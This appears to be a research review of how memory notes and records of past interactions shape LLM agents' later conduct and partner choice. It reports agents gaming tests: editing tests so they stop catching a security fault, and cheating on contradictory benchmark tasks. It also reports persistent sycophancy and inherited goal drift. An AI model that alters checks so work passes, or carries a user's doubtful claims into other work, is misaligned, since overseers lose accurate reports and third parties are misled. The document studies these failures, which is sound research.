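The last set of experiments involved no unusual request. The agent repaired ten outdated software tests, one per session. Each time the code was correct and locked, so the agent was right to change the test, and its notes often recorded this as a procedure. Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases, where the test was right and the locked code had a fault, such as giving an unknown user administrator's rights. In 82 per cent of episodes, Sonnet 5 with its notes altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3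 per cent without memory and 1 per cent with transcripts. For this model, the harm came almost entirely from the written procedure rather than the experience it summarised.

They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, while Fable 5's went from 18 to 19. These rates count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Memory also changed how many runs finished, so neither comparison isolates its effect on cheating, but notes may affect Fable 5 more than the first comparison suggests.

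Individual notes seem to matter a lot. Opus 4.8 hid 8 per cent of the faults after five repair sessions, 41 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six series of notes, so one or two badly worded notes could explain the jump. A client that tests one copy of an agent may therefore learn little about another copy with the same kind of experience.

Liang and colleagues chose every test task to lie outside the scope of the memory, so their rates show that the problem can happen but don't measure how often it does. The agents' memory also held little besides the one note. When the researchers first added up to 2,300 characters of harmless facts about the user, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent improvement.

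### Personal traits and doubtful claims

A memory can affect other tasks even if it contains no instruction. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents five or six memories about a user's private life, then a professional task that required choosing settings for a tool. For instance, one user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between quick and comprehensive checks before merging a large product catalogue. When the memories showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, eight models changed 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when equally detailed memories showed no such trait.

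These are worst cases, because a program revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. The memories also tended to share words with the settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the excess over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. The figures after the swap are probably a better guide than the headline rates, though they still come from scenarios selected to produce the effect. Settings of this kind are fairly common in real tools. A scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 tools as susceptible, and the researchers induced the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 others.

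Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a claim it accepted from a user and relies on it in later conversations. In one task, a user who runs a decluttering business insists on the doubtful claim that discarding belongings is never right. When the user asks in a new session for a guide for new clients, the agent writes one that tells them to catalogue and keep everything. The guide passes the user's opinion on to people who never spoke to the agent.

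They ran 1,600 such tasks with 16 models on two systems for personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6 per cent of runs where it hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so some of that gap could arise because they saved claims they were already likely to rely on. Comparing only runs of the same task reduces the gap to 28 percentage points.

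In some tasks, the later questions were about a different subject. Saving the claim in these tasks raised failures from 17.8 to 43.4 per cent, or 26 points. When the subject stayed the same, saving claims about personal preferences raised failures by 38 points. Changing the subject therefore reduced the effect by about a third, though this is a rough estimate because the two groups of tasks used different claims.

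Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In four model families, the latest generation failed in 41 per cent of runs with a saved claim and 17 per cent without one, compared with 76 and 47 per cent for the previous generation. The newer models accepted far fewer claims, but a saved claim still raised their failure rate by 24 percentage points, not much less than the 29-point increase in the older models.

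### Remedies

Liang and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they tested. Developers could train models to record each permission with its task, its occasion and the person who gave it. The software around the model could ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Or models could learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high.

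Mao and colleagues tested something close to this last idea with one model, MiniMax-M3. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered its failure rate on the same subject from 36.3 to 27.8 per cent under Hermes-Agent. Asking it to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30.3 per cent. When the user only retracted the claim in conversation, the rate was still 33.6 per cent. A general warning about notes will presumably also make an agent rely less on the useful ones, an effect these figures don't include.

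A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the overall failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. It also reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent, but given how often this model failed with and without a saved claim, that should account for only about 2 of those 6 points. The notes the agent still wrote were less likely to present the claim as settled, which probably explains much of the rest. If so, developers may gain more from changing how an agent words its notes than from reducing how many it writes. This seems to conflict with the finding that narrow permission notes were nearly as harmful as broad ones, but wording may matter less for permissions, because an agent can doubt a claim that a note attributes to the user, while a precisely described permission still allows it to act.

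### Rejected work and the next worker

None of these users treated the agent badly. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) tested mistreatment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, using 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" in a team of four and was asked to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager gave clear feedback and soon accepted the work. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, the division of pay, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. Afterwards, the agents answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

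Repeated unexplained rejection made the agents more doubtful that the system they worked in was legitimate. The shift was 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Sonnet's answers varied little between sessions, so for Sonnet this counts statistically as a medium-sized effect. The manager's tone and the pay made no large difference. If the purchasing agent is similar, a rude client who explains what is wrong with an order may affect it less than a polite one who keeps rejecting good orders without explanation.

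In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future copy of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents read these notes and did the easy version of the job. Those whose predecessors had faced repeated rejection still gave more critical answers on average. This is closer than the other experiments to a test of whether one partner's influence carries over to another, because the new agents had a manager who treated them well.

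However, these are survey answers, not conduct. Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that disaffected agents might shirk or sabotage their work, but they leave testing this to future research. A reader of their essay objected that the models had recognised and completed a familiar story about a frustrated worker under a bad manager. They largely accept this description, but reply that playing such a role could still change an agent's decisions about an insurance claim or a job application.

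That reply is reasonable, but the objection still matters for prediction. If the agents were playing a role, the effect should depend on how closely the situation resembles the story. This situation had a boss, unequal pay, a threat of dismissal and a questionnaire about unions. The same rejections from an automated checking program, with no manager or pay involved, should then have little effect. If the effect persisted, the role would be a poor explanation. The models also sometimes showed signs of knowing they were in a study, which could have shifted their answers in either direction.

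### Taking over another agent's record

An agent can also pick up habits from the record of an agent it replaces. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund, while messages from outsiders urged the models to consider the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually gave in. The newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini and saw its record, they generally moved further away from the goal. Models that reasoned at length resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

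This result comes closer than the repeated games to showing that models continue the behaviour in their record, because the same models had resisted the same kind of pressure on their own. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own moves. The outsiders in the simulation praised an agent that drifted, so the record differed in what they said as well as in what the agent did.

Some of the measured drift also came from stocks that the previous manager, GPT-4o-mini, had bought, because the score depends on how the whole fund is invested. In one version of the experiment, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. They broke an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, but they hadn't adopted a new goal.

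The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably in the corresponding test. In the investment fund, every takeover from a pressured GPT-4o-mini started from the same run, so a record from another run might have given different results.

### Two studies of Moltbook

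Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents post, comment and vote. If ordinary contact with many partners changes agents, the effect should be visible there. Two studies of the site reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found little sign of influence. They measured how similar two posts were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the posts' meaning. They first checked whether an agent's next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring posts among its previous ten than to the low-scoring ones. The result was almost the same as when they shuffled the scores at random. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. On average, its posts moved no closer to that post after the comment, and the change was much the same when they measured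 it against a random post from the same day.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents drifted from their declared personas after social reward. The study measured how similar 9,214 agents' posts were to their profile descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71 per cent of the agents moved away from their descriptions.

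Both findings can be true because they measure different things. An agent can drift from its profile without moving towards what earned it votes. But nothing shows that votes caused the change in the second finding. Feng and colleagues also found that similarity declined over agents' first week in general, and that 57 per cent of all posts on the site belonged to a token-trading craze, with 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. An agent that joined the craze after its best-received post would show the same drift regardless of the votes. Repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post by each agent would show how much of the fall is related to reward.

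Li and colleagues' study has better controls, so it is better evidence on influence, but the influence it looked for was weak. Nearly two-thirds of posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments, and a score can't change an agent that never reads it. The absence of an effect on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about the influence of a client that works with an agent every day and whose remarks go straight into the agent's notes.

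### Measuring the extent of carry-over

Reports of real failures give only a rough idea of how much this matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 types. They found accumulated behavioural drift in 56 of them (8 per cent), meaning that repeated interaction moved an agent away from its role or its user's wishes. Of these, 43 involved agents with little autonomy and 13 involved largely autonomous agents. In one, customers of an office vending business gradually talked a Claude agent into discounts and free goods until the business went broke.

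The 8 per cent describes what people reported, not how often drift happens, and includes much besides carry-over. It probably also misses many cases of carry-over. A client who gets slow, guarded service from an agent can't know that another client's disputes caused it, so nobody would report it as drift.

An experiment could measure $\kappa$ directly. In each run, an agent would work for a simulated month with one client, who would be patient in half the runs and hostile in the other half. The tester would then freeze the agent's memory and present the same orders twice, once as coming from that client and once as coming from a stranger. If earlier hostility lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points on the client's orders and by 15 on the stranger's, $\kappa$ would be $15/(45+15)$, or a quarter. With 400 orders in each of the four groups, the standard error of that estimate would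 be about 0.05 if the orders were independent. But orders handled with the same notes tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should spread them over several dozen separately formed memories.

The agent should choose what to save, and its memory should already contain months of ordinary material. The test orders should come from real logs, so that the test measures how often carry-over matters as well as whether it can occur. A second version could keep each client's notes in a separate file. If service to the stranger then recovered, developers would have a simple remedy. If it didn't, the likely cause would be that the agent had saved general working habits, such as always getting written confirmation, in notes it uses for every client.

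A provider whose clients share memory stores could learn even more by assigning new clients to stores at random, then checking whether existing clients' results get worse after a demanding newcomer joins.

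## Whether records of past conduct improve the choice of partner

A client that can choose among several agents has a practical reason to record how each one performed. The records are useful only if they lead the client to a better choice and that choice results in better work. Researchers have begun to test both steps on language-model agents that decide which other agents to consult.

### Trying new partners and returning to known ones

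A client learns only about the agents it uses. If it always returns to the agent with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying others, it will give some of its orders to worse agents. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown odds.

Suppose one agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. A client tries each once, then always uses the one with the higher success rate so far. The better agent fails its trial and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The better agent's observed rate is then 0, while the worse agent's will always stay above 0, so the client never uses the better agent again.

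A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB). The client picks the agent with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is agent $j$'s observed success rate, $n_j$ is how often the client has used it, and $t$ is the total number of orders. If one agent has succeeded in 12 of 16 orders and another in 1 of 4, their values are 0.75 + 0.61 = 1.36 and 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47. The client gives the second agent another try, because four orders are too few to rule it out.

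Language models often don't explore like this by themselves. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models delegated arithmetic questions to two peers with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent. In most of the 30 runs, a model settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept it for nearly all 50 rounds. Often it was the worse peer. In a harder test with four different models, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 choices. Telling models to balance exploration against reuse didn't solve the problem, and sometimes they did worse than random choice.

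Shared ratings can fail for the same reason. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* describes Cairn, a public log where agents rate the tools and agents they use. In a simulation, Cairn identified lying agents almost perfectly when other agents chose partners at random (an F1 of 1.00) or in proportion to their scores (0.94). When agents used only partners that already had good scores and enough evidence, F1 fell to 0.07. According to the paper, this filter prevented the interactions that would have produced ratings exposing the liars.

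### Six agents, two with the evidence

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether records from earlier tasks help agents choose better partners. Six copies of a language model answered questions that each required facts from two passages. Every agent received one passage. The same two agents always got the passages with the evidence, the other four got irrelevant ones, and none of them knew which passages the others had.

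Each agent first answered alone. In each of three further rounds, it read one agent's latest answer, possibly its own, and then revised. A program chose which answer it read, using a rule from Choi and colleagues. The rule predicts the reward from nine numbers, such as how much the two answers differ and how useful that peer has been, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. The reward was the average of the agent's new score and its improvement in score. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

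The program learned from 40 questions and then answered 40 new ones. It started the second set with empty records, with its saved records, or with the saved records shuffled among the agents, and it kept learning in all three conditions. Chu and colleagues call the version with saved records PeerMem. They ran the experiment 12 times with each of two models and compared the conditions within each run.

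The measure of partner choice is regret, the gap between the average reward from the peer an agent chose and the average from the peer that was best in hindsight. The table gives the effect of saved records compared with empty ones, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. One point of answer score is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Saved minus empty records | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
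| Selection regret | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Share of choices that went to another agent with evidence | +4.88 points (0.77 to 9.00) | +4.09 points (1.80 to 6.37) |
| Final answer score | −1.26 points (−3.15 to 0.62) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to 1.04) |

Saved records modestly improved the choice of partner. On Qwen, total regret was 73.5 with random choice, 53.3 when starting with empty records and 49.4 when starting with saved records, so most of the improvement came from learning during the test. On Gemma, the advantage of saved records in choosing evidence holders shrank from 9.6 points in the first half of the test to 2.2 in the second, as the program that started with empty records caught up.

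Shuffled records gave Qwen almost exactly the same regret as empty ones, which suggests that the benefit came from matching each record to the right agent. For Gemma, the difference between saved and shuffled records could be due to chance. The shuffle was also incomplete, since about a third of the records about evidence holders were still attached to an evidence holder.

The answers did not detectably improve with either model, partly because too few choices changed to have much effect. On Qwen, reading an agent with evidence instead of one without it added about 5 points per revision. Only 4.88 per cent of choices changed, so the expected gain over three revisions was about 0.7 points. Detecting a gain that small reliably would take about 140 paired runs rather than the 12 used.

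Readers also have to make good use of what they read. They saw only the other agent's short answer, without its passage or reasoning, so they had little basis for deciding which of two answers was right. In one case, a Qwen agent with the evidence correctly answered "Mumbai", then changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading "Unknown" from an agent without the evidence.

### When the evidence moved

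In a further study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to two different agents after the first 40 questions. Saved records then lowered the answer score by 1.50 points (−2.79 to −0.20), compared with 0.11 points (−1.92 to 1.70) when the same agents kept the evidence. The difference between these effects, which was the comparison they had chosen in advance, was −1.38 points (−3.50 to 0.73). Outdated records may therefore do harm, but the study doesn't establish this because the interval for the difference includes zero.

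Agents with saved records chose themselves 5 percentage points more often than agents with empty records did, but they didn't keep choosing the former evidence holders. A former evidence holder had learned that its own answers were good, which may have made it slower to consult others after it lost the evidence. If so, an agent's outdated record about itself can do as much damage as one about a partner.

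### An easy case for a trust model

In the main experiment, an agent's usefulness depended mainly on which passage it held, however often it was consulted. The agents kept no notes from one question to the next, so only the program that chose which agent to read had a lasting memory. Past interactions therefore gave the program evidence about the agents but did not change how the agents behaved.

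The program also received an accurate score after every revision, it didn't depend on witnesses, and the best partners stayed the same. Most clients of a purchasing agent would have none of these advantages. Even with them, saved records brought no detectable gain in accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that a better trust score means better work. Richer messages between the agents, though, might have let them benefit more from the same choices.

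The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents with memory that react to how others treat them. Saved records could be more helpful with such agents, because a good relationship is worth returning to, but also more misleading, because a record would describe how the partner responded to one particular reader.

### What other designs record

Four other designs do not require a rater to record how it treated the agent, but some could include such a record more easily than others.

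*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) keeps a separate beta score for each agent, skill and type of task. The type covers difficulty, whether the steps depend on one another, and whether the task needs tools. The system ranks agents by each score's mean minus half its standard deviation, so an agent with three successes in three tries (0.72) ranks below one with 30 in 38 (0.74). UCB does the opposite and favours agents with little evidence. Subtracting uncertainty prevents rash delegation, but it can leave a good newcomer untried. Qiao's argument that the system's losses grow slowly relies on a standard result for rules that explore, so it may not apply to this system.

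Using separate scores instead of a single one raised the success rate on 300 software problems from 22.3 to 31.4 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from problems with dependent steps, where the single score had repeatedly led to the choice of an agent that was good only at isolated edits. Qiao also reports a gain from 0.381 to 0.442 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but the figures contain an error. Given the stated number of tasks at each level, the overall score could not exceed 0.404 even if every middle-level task had succeeded.

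The task type could also include the rater's conduct, with separate scores for patient and hostile treatment, but more categories leave less evidence in each. Accuracy on GAIA fell to 0.395 when Qiao went from 3 categories to 12. In the system's tests on changing agents, the changes were sudden, gradual or periodic, and they had outside causes, such as a failing online service, rather than the rater's behaviour.

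Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, replace fixed categories with degrees of similarity. Their system represents each task as a list of numbers $\phi$ of length 1 and gives each past result $c_i$ a value of +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Its competence score for a new task is, apart from a constant,

$$s = \sum_i \gamma^{\,\text{age}_i}\, c_i\, (\phi_i \cdot \phi)^2$$

The first memory weights each past result by a forgetting factor $\gamma$ and by its similarity to the current task, so a result from an unrelated task counts for almost nothing. A second memory tracks which peers tend to be right or wrong together, since agreement between peers with the same weaknesses is poor evidence. A judging model uses both memories to pick one of the peers' answers.

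Feng, Yang and Poria simulated a change in reliability by taking questions that the peer who was usually best had answered correctly and another peer had answered incorrectly, then swapping their answers. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge.

| Correct answers (%) by share of eligible questions swapped | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without records | 66.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
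| Judge with Σ-Mem | 71.8 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| Discounted beta score, no judge | 51.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
| Best single peer, chosen in hindsight | 55.7 | 62.9 | 69.7 | 75.8 |

Records helped when they pointed clearly to one peer or another and hurt when half the answers were swapped. With 90 per cent swapped, Σ-Mem was barely better than always using one peer, and even the simple beta score came close. The researchers changed only which peer got credit for an answer, not how the peers behaved. The system doesn't record the rater's conduct, although $\phi$ could include it. Results from clients who behaved similarly would then get more weight.

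*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines ratings with exploration. Agents score one another's solutions, the scores raise or lower each agent's reputation, and a version of UCB selects the next team. Ratings from agents with higher reputations count for more, but the difference is limited because each reputation $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are proportional to $e^r$. A rater with a reputation of 0 therefore still has 37 per cent of the influence of a rater with a reputation of 1. The published penalty formula also contradicts the paper's explanation of it, because it deducts less reputation for a very bad solution than for a mediocre one.

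With a pool of 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks, compared with 88.3 per cent for the next best system. But Lou and colleagues told each agent to have low, medium or high ability in its prompt, which contained no ratings. They also assume that an outcome depends only on the current choice of agent, not on earlier choices or results, which can be false when agents have memory. DRF stores who gave each score but not how the rater treated the agent.

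Cairn comes closest to recording how the rater treated the other party, because its ratings can include a task description and a written explanation. A client could write that it disputed every order, and others could search for this, but Cairn has no specific field for it. Automatic ratings capture a little of the rater's conduct, since a small model reads the request as well as part of the result. Warnings are harder to find than praise. A search returned the right entry in the top five results 34 per cent of the time for tools and data sources with mostly bad ratings, and 72 per cent for the others.

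*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* argues that such observations are worth sharing because they concern the resource, not the caller. That is reasonable for a database, but it fails for an agent that responds to how each caller treats it, as it did for the two witnesses who dealt with a tit-for-tat player. Cairn's simulated agents followed preset behaviours. Some answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, but raters could not influence when they switched. A trial on 5,000 real agents from Moltbook used a model that only read their comments, so the agents had no rater to respond to.

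### Partners that react

Other experiments let agents react to one another's records, with mixed results. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation in games. Showing agents a partner's reputation worked much less well than having the same partners meet repeatedly, and agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. A good record can therefore lead to worse treatment, and a partner that responds to how it is treated may then behave worse than its record suggests.

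*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sellers who know better than their customers what the customers need. Among sellers instructed to value everyone's total income, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate service but increased unnecessary service. Repeated dealings did little to keep sellers honest, because the customers didn't punish dishonesty.

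A test of partner choice could extend the design by Chu and colleagues. The six agents would keep notes between questions, and each reader would give considerate or dismissive feedback after every consultation. In the second set of questions, some readers would use their own records, some the records of a reader who had behaved similarly, and some those of a reader who had behaved differently. If all three kinds of record worked equally well, the rater's conduct would hardly matter. If only the records from readers who had behaved differently failed, ratings would need to state how the rater behaved. If only a reader's own records helped, stating the rater's behaviour wouldn't be enough, because agents would be responding to particular partners. Erasing the agents' notes in half the runs would show how much of the benefit depended on their memory.

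The test should also include agents given uninformative records. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* gives some negotiating agents random trust scores or a fixed score of 0.5 for everyone. An agent might negotiate differently just because its prompt mentions trust, and this comparison separates that effect from the value of accurate scores.

Regret would also need a new definition. Suppose every partner does good work 90 per cent of the time for a considerate reader and 20 per cent of the time for a dismissive one. A dismissive reader's regret would be close to zero whichever partner it chose, because they would all do equally badly for it. It would appear to choose perfectly, even though its own behaviour had lowered its partners' success rate by 70 percentage points.
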